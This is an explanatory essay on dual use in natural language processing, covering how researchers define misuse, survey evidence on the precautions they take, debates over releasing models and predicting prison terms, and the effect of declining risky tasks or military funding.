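# How NLP researchers try to limit the misuse of their own work, and whether it works

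## What counts as misuse of NLP research, and what can a researcher do about it?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the study and building of computer systems that handle human language. Its tasks include translating a sentence, summarising a report, judging whether a post is abusive and guessing who wrote an anonymous letter. The field also includes the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Academics and company researchers in NLP publish mostly at conferences, many of them run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society.

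Along with a paper, researchers often release the dataset they collected, the code they wrote and the model they trained. These reusable products are commonly called artefacts. The paper and the artefacts differ greatly in how much they help someone with bad intentions. A paper explains a method, which the reader still has to rebuild unless the code is available. A dataset supplies labelled examples that may have taken months of human work to produce, and sometimes the words of identifiable people. A trained model can be run immediately, and a modest amount of further training, known as fine-tuning, can often adapt it to a new purpose.

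Misuse is the deliberate use of an artefact or method to harm people. Accidental harm, such as when a system works badly for speakers of a minority dialect, needs different remedies. Better data will help those speakers, but it will not stop a police force from using the system to read their messages.

The Chinese Government is developing, and in some cases already testing, software that analyses public sentiment in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, according to *The party's AI*, a study by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. The stated purpose is to monitor and control communication in those languages across text, audio and video. Most commercial models handle the languages too poorly for this, and companies have little commercial reason to improve them, so the state pays for the work. *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality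 Through Informational Gaslighting* (Global Issues, 2026) names a laboratory at Minzu University as one of the developers, and lists cultural advocacy, dissent and religious activity among what the resulting platforms look for.

Covert propaganda is the other standard example. In June 2026 *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, by ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, described accounts of probable Chinese origin whose operators had generated social media comments and images blaming data centres for higher household electricity prices. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) then described a campaign built around a supposed expert institute in Israel. The campaign seems to have reached rather few people. In October, Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reported on a fake research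 centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. They used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, but much of the centre's published research came from local employees who apparently had no idea whom they worked for. ChatGPT is a commercial product rather than an academic release, so these cases show what misusers want from a text generator but are little evidence of how often they take it from published research.

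### Two definitions of dual use

Researchers mostly discuss such cases as "dual use". In export control, the European Union applies this term to goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. That definition fits only part of NLP, since a program that writes fake hotel reviews does harm without any military use.

*The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing* (Hovy and Spruit, 2016) introduced the term "dual use" to NLP. It used the term for the unintended consequences of research that negatively affect people's lives, even where the researchers intend no harm. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) drew on a survey of NLP researchers to define dual use more narrowly, as "the malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts that were developed without harmful intent". This definition requires a later user who intends harm as well as a maker who did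 not. Hovy and Spruit's wording specifies only that the maker did not intend the consequences.

A machine translation system shows gender bias when it turns a gender-neutral sentence about a doctor into one about a man. Kaffee and colleagues exclude this by name, because nobody is maliciously reusing anything and the bias comes from the data and the society that produced it. Hovy and Spruit's wording would include it, since the harm is real and the developers did not want it. Their paper's structure makes this less clear, though, because they discuss demographic bias earlier, as "exclusion", and introduce dual use as the problem that remains after researchers have dealt with that bias.

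A text generator that someone turns to propaganda counts under both definitions. *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (Leins, Lau and Baldwin, 2020) uses OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 as its example, because the company feared that people would fine-tune it to produce fake propaganda. Kaffee and colleagues' complaint that the older definition leaves out malicious reuse seems unfair, because many of Hovy and Spruit's examples involve it. They mention that stylometry, the statistical analysis of writing style, can settle the authorship of historical texts but also expose political dissenters, that text classifiers that decode slang could serve a censor, and that techniques for detecting fake reviews can also be used to write them.

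The definitions disagree again about software that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend. Kaffee and colleagues exclude it, this time because they consider its *primary* use harmful, even without a second, malicious use. The paper they cite here, by Leins and colleagues, is about software that predicts the length of prison terms, but the reasoning carries over because Leins and colleagues also saw the problem in the primary use rather than in any later abuse. Hovy and Spruit's wording would cover the case if the developers hoped for better decisions but the software instead treated defendants unjustly in a way the developers had not foreseen.

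Oddly, the same exclusion means that the minority-language models in China are not a dual-use problem under the narrower definition, because their builders made them for monitoring. If the builders had trained them on a Uyghur corpus that linguists had released for translation, the reuse of that corpus would be a dual-use problem. Kaffee and colleagues also restrict "harm" to "violence" and set aside "sanction", meaning violence that those in power see as justified. Read strictly, this might exclude from "harm" nearly any surveillance by a government that approves of its own conduct. They can hardly have meant that, since their proposed checklist includes a question about surveillance by "companies or governmental institutions".

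The narrower definition is more useful for preventing misuse because it picks out cases with an adversary, who will try to get around whatever the researcher does. It does not cover everything harmful. The broader definition is still in use. In *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, van Miltenburg (2025) deliberately chose it for a survey of researchers who work on text generation, and their answers ranged from scams to energy consumption and the loss of linguistic variety. Surveys about "dual use" may therefore cover rather different things.

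### Why the question falls to researchers

University ethics boards attend mainly to the people a project studies, so they can miss ways the work might be misused. This focus comes from medicine, where scientists drew up rules to protect the subjects of experiments after the Nuremberg trials revealed what Nazi doctors had done in the name of research. Institutions came to appoint boards to apply those rules. Hovy and Spruit observe that a project on an existing collection of text is unlikely to concern these boards, and most NLP projects used to be of that kind. Kaffee and colleagues describe the same gap in machine learning, where boards typically review work that involves human annotators or subjects and rarely consider the wider effects on society. A team could use public blog posts to build a tool for unmasking anonymous bloggers, and no board would have to review it. Even when a board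 does review a project, the experiment can satisfy the requirements and still violate ethical norms, as *NLP Meets the World* (2025) points out.

The profession's own rules are broader. ACL has adopted the June 2018 ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a general society for computing professionals. Under its first principle, members should consider whether the results of their efforts "will be used in socially responsible ways" (ACM, 2018). The principle on avoiding harm covers unintended harm, which those responsible must undo or mitigate as far as they can. The privacy principle requires precautions against re-identification, which means working out who the people in anonymised data are. In a foreword, the ACM's president calls computing professionals "the first line of defense against the misuse of technology".

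It is unclear how much ACL's code of ethics binds anyone. Under the code, members who notice a breach should consider reporting it, and a report "may result in remedial action". Leins and colleagues call the code deliberately abstract, and it doesn't settle whether someone who publishes a dataset is among "those responsible" when a stranger misuses it. The code did give conferences a standard to apply. Before ACL adopted it, the call for papers at EMNLP, an ACL conference, gave reviewers no mechanism for ruling on a paper's ethics. The 2020 call required papers to conform with the code and reserved the right to reject them on ethical grounds.

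One of van Miltenburg's respondents called the question about negative effects ridiculous and asked what the negative effects of matches or a hammer would be. Any tool can do harm, but the inventor of a new one, unlike a seller of hammers, knows early what it can do and can choose whether and in what form to release it. Both advantages are gone soon after publication. Hovy and Spruit's doubt is harder to answer. They thought dual-use problems "hardly addressable on the level of the individual researcher" and looked to a concerted effort by the whole community.

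### Where each measure could stop a misuser

Before someone can misuse NLP research, the method or artefact has to exist, and they have to obtain it and often adapt it. They then use it against somebody. Researchers can take measures at different points in a project, and these affect different steps in this sequence.

A researcher can avoid tasks that seem easy to misuse. They can also turn down funders, and Hovy and Spruit mention scholars who refuse military money on moral grounds. Avoiding the work would stop a misuser earliest, since there would be nothing to obtain, provided that nobody else does it. It also demands the most foresight because, as Kaffee and colleagues remark, harms are often easier to identify once the artefacts exist.

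Researchers building a dataset usually anonymise it, which means altering the data so that nobody can identify the people in it by reasonable means. This could stop a misuser who has the dataset from identifying someone in it, but not from training a model on it and applying that model to other people. For example, a classifier trained on perfectly anonymous posts by dissidents may still learn to recognise dissent in other people's posts.

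Researchers have the most direct control at release, because a misuser must first obtain the artefact. They can withhold it, release it only to people who identify themselves or accept terms (gated release), or publish weaker versions of a model before stronger ones (staged release). They can also attach a behavioural-use licence, which permits reuse but forbids listed harmful purposes. A licence does not stop a misuser from downloading the artefact, so it works only if they have scruples or fear that someone will notice and enforce the terms. Any limit on access can also shut out people who have good reasons to want it.

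When writing up their work, researchers can add a dataset statement, which describes where the data came from, whom it represents and what it is for, and an ethics statement on the work's social effects. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026), a retrospective on twenty years of research, makes the modest claim that documentation can make people less likely to take a model for an authoritative decision-making system. That would help well-meaning users avoid a mistake. Neither statement stops determined misusers, such as someone who wants to track dissidents, because they already know the researchers would disapprove.

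Review comes last, and it can affect a misuser only through what the authors do. Authors who submit to ACL conferences through the shared reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review, fill in the Responsible NLP Checklist. Its questions, reprinted in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026), include whether the authors discussed potential risks, specified the intended use of what they created, and took steps to protect people named in the data. Conferences can also send a paper to a separate ethics review by people the organisers appoint. For the 2021 conference, ACL's *Ethics FAQ* provided for conditional acceptance, in which reviewers checked the paper's ethics again before accepting the final version. An ethics review might lead authors to withdraw a dataset or restrict access to it. But if it only adds a paragraph to the paper, it does not hinder a misuser, and the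 code may already be online by then.

### Adoption, conduct and harm

Saying that a measure "works" can mean that researchers adopt it, that it changes what they do, or that it reduces harm. Proving one of these does not prove the next.

Adoption is the easiest to observe but the weakest evidence that a safeguard works. According to ACL's *Code of Conduct*, everyone who registers for its 2026 conference agrees to follow the code of ethics, so formal adoption among participants is automatically universal.

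McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether such a code affects people's decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short dilemmas, such as whether to take an employer's data home or write software that cheats an emissions test. About half the participants, chosen at random, first saw a brief version of the ACM code with a link to the full text. The others were told only that their imaginary company had strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any dilemma. The groups may have been too small to detect a modest effect, the decisions were hypothetical, and none concerned NLP research. Still, the result counts against the idea that showing people a code improves their choices. News of real cases may have more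 effect. None of the 19 students who recognised the real emissions scandal behind one dilemma said they would write the cheating software, although they may have differed from their classmates in other ways.

Published papers also show a gap between what researchers say about misuse and what they do. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviews 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, a neighbouring field where the potential for misuse is obvious. About 57% of the papers acknowledge dual use, while 15% report a concrete countermeasure, or 33% if general advice to defenders is counted. Papers that acknowledge dual use report concrete countermeasures more often than the rest (23% against 4%), but with so few papers the difference could be due to chance. In addition, 43% of the papers released no code and gave no security reason for it. Some of these researchers may have withheld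 their code to prevent misuse, in which case counting what papers state would understate what researchers do.

Evidence on harm is the hardest to get. OpenAI can see propagandists at work because they have to use its servers, and it can close their accounts, but a researcher who has put a dataset on a public website might see only a count of downloads. An absence of reported misuse is also hard to interpret. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019 and, as Leins and colleagues recount, found minimal evidence of misuse. The caution may have worked, or the model may not have been much use to propagandists. Telling which would require knowing what misusers would have done with the full model from the start.

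## What do NLP researchers say they do?

The best evidence on what NLP researchers do about misuse is still the 2022 survey from which Kaffee and colleagues developed their definition of dual use. They ran it as an anonymous online form from April to the end of June, and advertised it on Twitter, professional mailing lists and Reddit. The form had 23 questions, which were a mix of multiple choice, rating scales and free text. 256 people started it, but only 48 finished. The team discarded the partial responses, most of which covered little beyond the opening questions about background.

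Of the 48 participants, 62.5% worked in academia, and PhD students were the largest group. Three worked in Asia, one in Africa, and almost everyone else in Europe or North America, so the results show how Western researchers see the problem.

Of the NLP researchers surveyed, 77% called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, though only 46% said they thought about it often or always. The survey gave them an early draft definition of dual use, which 56% accepted but many found vague, so they may not all have understood the term the same way.

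Participants could easily think of harmful uses for their own work. They often mentioned surveillance, the oppression of particular groups, and manipulation such as disinformation. They thought about these risks mostly when coming up with ideas and writing papers, and less after submitting or publishing. An author who first notices a risk while writing can still withhold the code, but has already built the system. However, 58.3% also ticked "none of these stages". Because these participants had ticked individual stages too, Kaffee and colleagues took this as a complaint about the list. Given this contradiction, the answers about timing deserve little weight.

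### The measures they named

Participants then described in their own words what measures, if any, they took to limit the misuse of their research. Kaffee and colleagues sorted the answers into six categories:

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Task selection | Which problems the researcher works on | Choosing problems that seem less prone to misuse; declining jobs or projects because of how others would use the models |
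| Communication | Telling readers and colleagues about risks | Writing the paper so that the risks are clear; ethics statements |
| Limited access | Who can obtain the artefacts, and on what terms | Limiting access to data and code; licensing; work on regulation |
| Dataset creation | How others might reuse a dataset | Anonymising the data; processing it locally; dataset statements |
| Funding | Where the money comes from | Accepting or rejecting projects because of the funding agency |
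| None | No measures | The comment "None" |

The largest share of participants, 31.8%, took no measures. The most common measure was task selection, at 22.7%. It is also among the hardest for an outsider to verify, because a conference can check whether a paper has an ethics statement but not which papers a researcher decided not to write. Participants said little about how they recognise a safe task. One favoured "niche tasks which (hopefully) can't be generalised such that they become harmful".

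Some of the categories combine measures that work differently. "Limited access" includes both refusing to release a model and putting it online with a licence, although only withholding it keeps it from a misuser. "Dataset creation" covers both removing people's names and describing where the data came from, so even an exact count for each category would not show how many researchers anonymise their data.

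### How far to trust the percentages

It is unclear what total the percentages for measures are based on. Other results match whole numbers of people out of 48: 77% is 37 people, 46% is 22 and 62.5% is 30. But no whole number out of 48 gives the 31.8% or 22.7% reported for measures. Those percentages match 14 and 10 people out of 44, so perhaps four people wrote something the team could not use. They also match 21 and 15 out of 66, which could happen if the team counted measures rather than people, so that someone who both anonymised data and wrote ethics statements counted twice. In that case, 21 of the 48 participants, or 44%, took no measures.

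Whether 14 or 21 people took no measures affects how bad the result looks. Kaffee and colleagues contrast the widespread concern with the lack of action, but taking no measures is not necessarily careless. Someone who studies how languages form plurals may reasonably think that nobody would bother to misuse the work. Eleven of the 48 respondents did not call dual use important, so at least three of the 14, or ten of the 21, considered it important and still took no measures.

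The sample is also small. For a random sample of 44 people, the 95% margin of error on the 31.8% who reported doing nothing is 1.96 × √(0.318 × 0.682 / 44), or about 14 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 18% to 46%. The margin on the 22.7% who reported choosing tasks carefully is about 12 points, so the survey doesn't establish that doing nothing is more common.

These margins assume a random sample, but this sample was not random. The form began by explaining that it concerned the danger of misuse, and people who cared about the subject had more reason to finish, as Kaffee and colleagues acknowledge. Finishing also took some patience, because participants had to list the tasks they worked on and describe a problematic use for each. A few sceptics did finish, including one who commented "Please don't ruin science", but concern and precautions are probably still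 rarer among NLP researchers generally than among these 48.

The open question about measures may have had the opposite effect, because people who have to recall their precautions without a list will forget some of the routine ones. A researcher who removes names from every dataset may think of this as ordinary data cleaning, but would have ticked a box marked "anonymisation" if offered one. It is hard to say which effect is larger, but the bias towards interested people seems more serious, because four out of five participants dropped out.

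Published papers offer a partial check on how concerned researchers are. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) surveys work that combines NLP with computer security, a field whose researchers ought to be unusually alert to people with bad intentions. Only 37% of the papers mentioned misuse, though it was the potential harm they mentioned most often. In most papers, misuse was an afterthought, if it appeared at all. Authors can think about misuse without writing about it, but the gap between 37% of papers and 77% of survey participants is about what one would expect if the people who finished the survey were mainly those concerned about misuse.

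### Whether releasing a misusable system is wrong

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a larger survey from the same months, covers opinions rather than conduct. Respondents agreed or disagreed with 32 statements about the field and predicted how many of their colleagues would agree. The analysis includes 327 respondents who had co-authored at least two papers at ACL venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those who met that condition.

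One of the statements was that it is unethical to "build and publicly release" a system that people can easily use in harmful ways. Of the participants who took a side, 59% agreed at least weakly. Participants had predicted 57% on average, so they had a fairly accurate idea of how divided their field was. Women agreed much more often than men (74% versus 53%). Michael and colleagues concede that the statement is vague, since much depends on how easy the system is to misuse and how researchers release it.

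Kaffee and colleagues cite this result by its short label, which mentions only *building* easily misusable systems. Participants never saw that label. The full statement they saw also mentioned public release, so someone who thinks it acceptable to build such a system and keep it private could still agree with it. The 59% therefore suggests that a majority sees something wrong with careless release, but does not show that a majority would refuse to build such a system.

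Only 48% of participants agreed that it is inherently unethical to develop systems that predict people's inner characteristics, such as their emotions, gender identity or sexual orientation, whether or not anyone releases them. Several complained that the statement lumped passing emotions together with lasting traits, so some of the split probably comes from the wording. Even so, NLP researchers did not agree on whether to avoid a type of system with obvious uses in surveillance. And 74% agreed that ethical considerations can sometimes be at odds with the progress of science, which implies that most of them expect restraint to sometimes slow scientific progress.

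This survey had over 300 participants, so chance affects its results less than those of the smaller survey. The margin of error on the 59% figure is about five or six points. But this sample is also skewed towards the United States, which had 58% of participants but only 35% of ACL's members. The Asia-Pacific region had 8% of participants and 26% of members. More than a third of participants had heard about the survey through Twitter. We can therefore learn very little from either 2022 survey about researchers in China, India or Japan.

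### Surveys since ChatGPT

Both surveys closed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Since then, misuse has become much easier to imagine, and far more people have tools that generate fluent text. No later survey seems to have asked NLP researchers what precautions they take in their own work, but two cover related topics.

The first survey began when ACL's executive board asked all of the society's special interest groups about the possible negative effects of their research. Emiel van Miltenburg then chaired SIGGEN, the group for natural language generation (systems that produce text). He turned the board's questions into a short survey and sent it to the group's mailing list in October 2024. Of the list's 400 to 500 members, 23 responded, or about one in twenty. Van Miltenburg presumes that they are not representative and gives no counts for most answers.

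Respondents named the best practices they were *aware of* for reducing harm, and did not say which of them they followed. Some wanted to educate users about the limits of generated text, or to make authors think about dual use. Others proposed technical measures:

- classifiers that catch malicious requests and outputs
- models that refuse certain tasks
- watermarks, which are hidden signals that let software recognise generated text

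Other suggestions concerned rules, such as requiring dataset statements or having ethics boards assess research proposals. Researchers could carry out few of the suggestions alone before publishing a paper. Watermarking, for instance, helps only if most available models use it.

None of the listed suggestions was to withhold a dataset or a model. One recommended the opposite, open-sourcing as much as possible so that others can examine the work critically. This is reasonable when the worry is hidden errors or bias, which outside scrutiny can uncover. The argument is much weaker when the worry is a propagandist, who benefits from the same openness. Respondents were answering a question about negative effects of every kind, so it's not surprising that their remedies suit accidental harm at least as well as misuse.

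Seven of the 23 respondents thought that some topics that might otherwise belong to the field were ethically or legally out of bounds. The others answered "no" or were unsure. The seven's examples included military applications, impersonating other people, manipulative persuasion and imitating the style of authors whose work is under copyright. Van Miltenburg replies that there can be good reasons to study each of these. For example, a team might generate manipulative text to train a detector. If many researchers reason this way, labelling a topic as sensitive will affect how they handle it more than whether they work on it.

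Two of the 23 respondents rejected the premise of the survey. One made the comparison with matches and a hammer. The other accepted that people could use text generation maliciously but did not consider this specific to NLP. Two out of 23 is not a reliable guide to how common the view is. It is probably more common among the hundreds who did not reply, because people who consider a survey pointless rarely fill it in.

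The second survey is far larger but less specific. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited almost 100,000 researchers who had published papers in four areas of AI, including computation and language, to respond in the summer of 2024. They analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited. Their published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. Results for NLP researchers alone might differ.

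Participants wrote down the one thing that most worried them about AI. Malicious use was the most common answer, though only 10.6% gave it. Another 9.9% mentioned what O'Donovan and colleagues call "misuse", meaning incorrect or inappropriate use. The boundary is blurry, since their example of misuse is a worry about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands". Together, the two categories cover at most 20.5% of the answers.

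Two thirds of participants agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects. They may not have had themselves in mind, since most of them worked at universities and may have taken "people who create AI systems" to mean companies such as OpenAI. Most participants also wanted advanced AI models to be open source, a term the survey left undefined. Since both views had majority support, some researchers must hold creators responsible for their systems' effects while also favoring open source, which would give up one of the main ways of controlling those effects.

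### Training and institutional support

In the 2022 survey, 37.5% of participants felt positive about their institution's support in preventing misuse. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that the majority do not feel adequately supported, which is a little too strong because some of the other 62.5% presumably chose the neutral option. Ethics boards were the most commonly available kind of support. About 61% of participants had used institutional support at some point, and 14% had no access to any. These figures may overstate how much help researchers get with misuse, since a researcher could have had a board approve a study with paid annotators without ever discussing misuse.

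The survey of text-generation researchers raised the concern that those in industry may lack access to an ethics board, which could make stricter conference rules impossible for them to follow. Company size probably matters a great deal. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) reports that companies with the most advanced AI models routinely take technical and procedural measures against misuse. The small and medium-sized firms it consulted commonly said that dual use was rarely a top priority, and they felt far less equipped to deal with it than the major companies. SIPRI consulted AI businesses in general, but a small NLP start-up is unlikely to be better placed.

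Universities could also teach students about misuse before they become researchers. In *Practising responsibility*, Nissim, Patti and Savoldi (2025) describe a course on ethics in NLP that the University of Groningen has offered to bachelor's students since 2021/22. They have also taught versions of it to master's students in Pavia and Turin. The course lasts six weeks, usually with one lecture and one seminar a week. Dual use is a modest part of it, covered in the fourth week along with other questions about how applications affect people.

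The teaching is practical. In one assignment, students choose published papers, check their ethics statements against the Responsible NLP Checklist, and discuss in class what such measures mean for the field. For the first year's final project, students interviewed experienced NLP researchers, most of them members of ACL's ethics committee. Later classes gave presentations in secondary schools or designed card games about AI ethics. These exercises should at least familiarize students with the documents they will have to write if they publish.

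Nissim and colleagues call the course a great success, based on students' work and comments. One student wrote that it had prompted them to consider how their own standard practices might have unwanted side effects. This is encouraging, but it concerns accidental harm more than misuse, and students' comments at the end of a course are weak evidence of how they will behave years later. The ACM code did not change decisions in McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill's experiment, which is a reason for caution, although six weeks of discussion is a much stronger intervention than a page of principles. Kaffee and colleagues also point out that education reaches only people with formal research training, and many of those who build NLP tools have none.

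## Does declining a task or a funder prevent misuse?

The most common precaution in the survey by Kaffee and colleagues was choosing tasks carefully, either by preferring niche problems or by declining jobs and projects. Some participants also turned down projects because of the funder. In both cases, the researcher has to recognise a risky task before starting it, and the precaution fails if somebody else takes the task on.

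Declining can also be awkward. *Abstracted Away* (2026) includes an account by early-career researchers who learned from media coverage that armed forces were using computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They refused to work on certain topics with certain people, despite the pressure to gain credibility in their field. Senior colleagues encouraged them to build "ethical" versions of the technology instead. Some also warned them not to become known as just the "ethics person" in their area.

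### Recognising a risky task

Because participants said so little about how they judged a task's risk, Kaffee and colleagues see a need for a standard framework. The nearest thing to a guide in their results is a set of ratings. Participants scored each task they worked on from 1 to 5, with 5 the most vulnerable to misuse. These are the averages for research areas with at least three answers:

| Research area | Average rating | Harms participants named |
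|---|---|---|
| NLP applications | 4.3 | Crime, oppression, manipulation |
| Ethics and NLP | 4.1 | Ethics washing, surveillance, plagiarism, oppression |
| Psycholinguistics | 4.0 | Cyberbullying, oppression |
| Text generation | 3.8 | Crime, cyberbullying, manipulation, oppression, ethics washing |
| Dialogue systems | 3.8 | Surveillance, crime |
| Machine translation and multilinguality | 3.3 | Surveillance, crime |
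| Machine learning for NLP | 3.2 | Military use, manipulation, oppression |
| Resources and evaluation | 3.1 | Ethics washing, surveillance, manipulation |
| Interpretability | 3.0 | Ethics washing, manipulation |
| Information extraction | 2.8 | Surveillance, censorship |
| Information retrieval and text mining | 2.7 | Surveillance |

The ranking is odd in places. Ethics research ranks as more vulnerable to misuse than text generation, perhaps because people who study ethics are better at thinking of misuses. One such misuse is "ethics washing", or using ethics research to play down a system's problems. Text mining ranks last, although the one harm named for it, surveillance, is among the most serious. Sentiment analysis is missing from the table, presumably because too few people rated it, although it was an option on the form and the software under development in China analyses public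 sentiment.

Participants rated only their own tasks, so different people judged each area. In an area with three answers, one person choosing 5 instead of 3 would raise the average by 0.67, about two fifths of the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Kaffee and colleagues also found a wide range of harms within each area and recommend thinking about specific uses. These ratings therefore don't give a researcher good reason to think that moving from text generation to text mining would be safer.

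In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, Hagendorff (2019) suggests more useful questions, including how many people the harm could affect, how soon it could happen, how much skill a misuser would need and whether anyone would notice. A classifier that detects dissent in a minority language raises concern on most of these, because it could affect a whole community and outsiders might never find out. The questions separate the severity of a misuse from its likelihood, which a single score cannot do, but researchers would have to guess many of the answers before the work exists.

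### The dispute over predicting prison terms

At the EMNLP conference in 2019, Chen and colleagues presented a model that predicts prison terms in Chinese court cases. It estimates a term for each charge and combines these into a prediction for the whole case. They built their dataset from published records of the Supreme People's Court, and suggested that judges could use the model to check their colleagues' decisions. Leins and colleagues used this paper as a test case to ask whether a conference should publish such work, who should decide, and on what basis.

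Some of their objections concern the data. Chen and colleagues had removed defendants' first names but not their surnames or other details, so some defendants were identifiable. They did not mention getting ethics approval or consulting legal authorities. If a court later overturned a conviction, the dataset would still imply guilt.

The more basic objection is to the model's purpose, and better data handling would not answer it. The model may have learned biases that lead to unequal sentencing, and it is unclear how much weight a judge should give its output. Leins and colleagues say it can be argued that algorithms should have no part in decisions about human freedom.

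They never quite say whether EMNLP should have rejected the paper. They find it ethically naive and do not accept the existence of similar datasets as an excuse, but they also doubt that ACL should act as an ethical gatekeeper or has the resources to. They describe a precedent from virology, where Ron Fouchier found a way to make bird flu transmissible between ferrets. The Dutch government made him apply for an export licence before he could publish, and later granted it. Leaving such decisions to a government would be an uncomfortable model for NLP when the likely misuser is itself a government.

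In *On the Ethical Limits of Natural Language Processing on Legal Text*, Tsarapatsanis and Aletras (2021) defended the paper. They had a stake in the matter because they had co-written an earlier study that predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. They argue that academic freedom should create a presumption in favour of research, so that objectors would have to show that harm is a real probability, rather than researchers having to prove that their work is safe. They saw no evidence that the Chinese authorities planned to let an algorithm decide cases, though they admit they are not experts on Chinese law or politics. They also warn against imposing European standards, such as those on privacy, on researchers elsewhere.

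Some threshold of this kind seems necessary, because critics could otherwise block almost any NLP paper by imagining a misuse. But Tsarapatsanis and Aletras treat use in court as an unlikely "dual use". It was the model's primary use, the one Leins and colleagues were objecting to, and Chen and colleagues had themselves proposed that judges use the model. Outsiders also rarely know what a court or security service is planning, so they will nearly always lose if they carry the whole burden of proof.

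The dispute matters less for researchers choosing their own topics. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras define academic freedom as the freedom to choose topics and standards of research without undue pressure. This freedom protects someone who declines a task as much as someone who accepts it. But if Chen and colleagues had dropped the topic, others would probably have continued working on it. A popular shared task, in which many teams compete on the same problem, already existed for predicting legal judgments.

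### "Someone else will do it"

The usual argument against declining is that someone else will do the work. Its strength depends on how many others could. If *n* other groups each have an independent chance *p* of doing the work in a given year, the chance that at least one does it that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 10 groups each have an independent 20% chance of doing the work in a given year, the chance that at least one does it is 89%. If one group withdraws, that falls to 87%. With only two groups, one withdrawal lowers it from 36% to 20%. For *n* groups that each have a chance *p*, the drop is *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), which is the chance that the group that withdrew would have been the only one to do the work that year.

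One person's refusal achieves very little on a popular topic but can matter a good deal on an obscure one, such as a language few researchers know. Each specialist who declines to work on China's minority-language tools may be hard to replace.

Refusing also delays the work. In the same example, the average wait until someone does it is 1 / (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*) years. If one of ten groups withdraws, the wait grows by about two weeks, whereas if one of two withdraws, it grows from 2.8 years to 5. A delay of two years could be useful if others use it to build a detector or pass a law, but two weeks is probably too short for either.

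Groups may not act independently, so a refusal could have a smaller or larger effect than this estimate. A funder who wants the work done will offer the rejected money to another group, which raises that group's chance of doing it. But a refusal may also persuade other groups to refuse. If two more of the ten do, the chance that at least one group does the work falls to 79% rather than 87%.

Hagendorff makes this second point, arguing that moral behaviour is "contagious". The supporting studies include work on the spread of solar panels and sustainable diets. Unlike a solar panel, a decision not to write a paper isn't visible to others, so a refusal probably has to be public to influence anyone.

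Public refusals may change some minds. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed computer science students in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Among 90 who were in their fourth year or had recently graduated, 30% were concerned about the military using their labour, but participants thought that only 17% of the field shared this concern. People who underestimate how many others share their concern may keep quiet, and seeing others refuse could correct that belief. Still, 48% had no such concern at all, and the sample was small and made up of volunteers.

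Hagendorff also replies that major innovations are not inevitable, so we can say only that others might do the work. This is correct, but what matters is how likely they are to do it. Later in the paper, Hagendorff accepts that other institutes may make the same discovery at the same time, and that in many cases wider availability is only a matter of time.

Students surveyed by Abdalla and colleagues commonly justified applying to companies whose conduct concerned them by arguing that someone else would take the job if they didn't. This replacement argument is stronger for jobs than for research topics, because an employer with a vacancy is looking for someone to fill it, while there may be nobody else ready to take up a topic.

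Some people refuse without expecting to change the outcome. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025) describes a declaration whose signatories were unwilling to work on producing, testing or using nuclear weapons. Pointing out that someone else would do the work does not refute their position. It is a good reason to decline, but it has no bearing on whether declining prevents misuse.

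### Turning down military money

Researchers who consider military use a misuse can refuse defence funding, but the armed forces can still read the work they publish. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) describes two NATO research activities on language models, one titled "Natural Language Processing for Defence". Participants in one of the activities began by evaluating models that industry had already built, and both activities aim to establish military uses by following civilian advances. A university group that refused defence funding could still have contributed to those advances.

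Refusing may have more effect on which questions researchers study. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), Widder, Gururaja and Suchman searched 7,187 documents from US Department of Defense funding calls issued between 2007 and 2023. They read selected calls closely, including many for "basic" research, meaning research without a specific application. One fellowship invites "blue sky" proposals but requires them to relate to long-term national security needs, and also aims to train students for the defence workforce. An army call for basic research on laser sensing mentions artillery targeting.

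Widder and colleagues argue that the label "basic" gives researchers "moral wiggle room" by letting them think of their work as unconnected to war. The wording of the calls supports this. However, they studied what the department asked for rather than what it received or used, so their evidence does not show what became of the research. They also chose examples to interpret and did not count how often such wording occurs.

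How much researchers lose by refusing varies greatly. Carnegie Mellon University gets 42% of its research funding from the Department of Defense, according to the same study, so a researcher there who refused military funding would give up a large source of money. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) warns that those who resist military work face career penalties and lose resources, and proposes that institutions review or veto military grants instead of leaving the choice to individuals. In the earlier example, a rule that removed five of the ten groups would lower the chance of the work being done from 89% to 67%, if the funder did not pay the remaining five more.

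Some advocates go further and propose "civil clauses", which ban military research at universities and civilian institutes. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* supports such clauses and also calls for all results of civilian projects to be open to the public. There are good reasons for both demands, but together they would keep military money out of the university while letting the military use its results for free.

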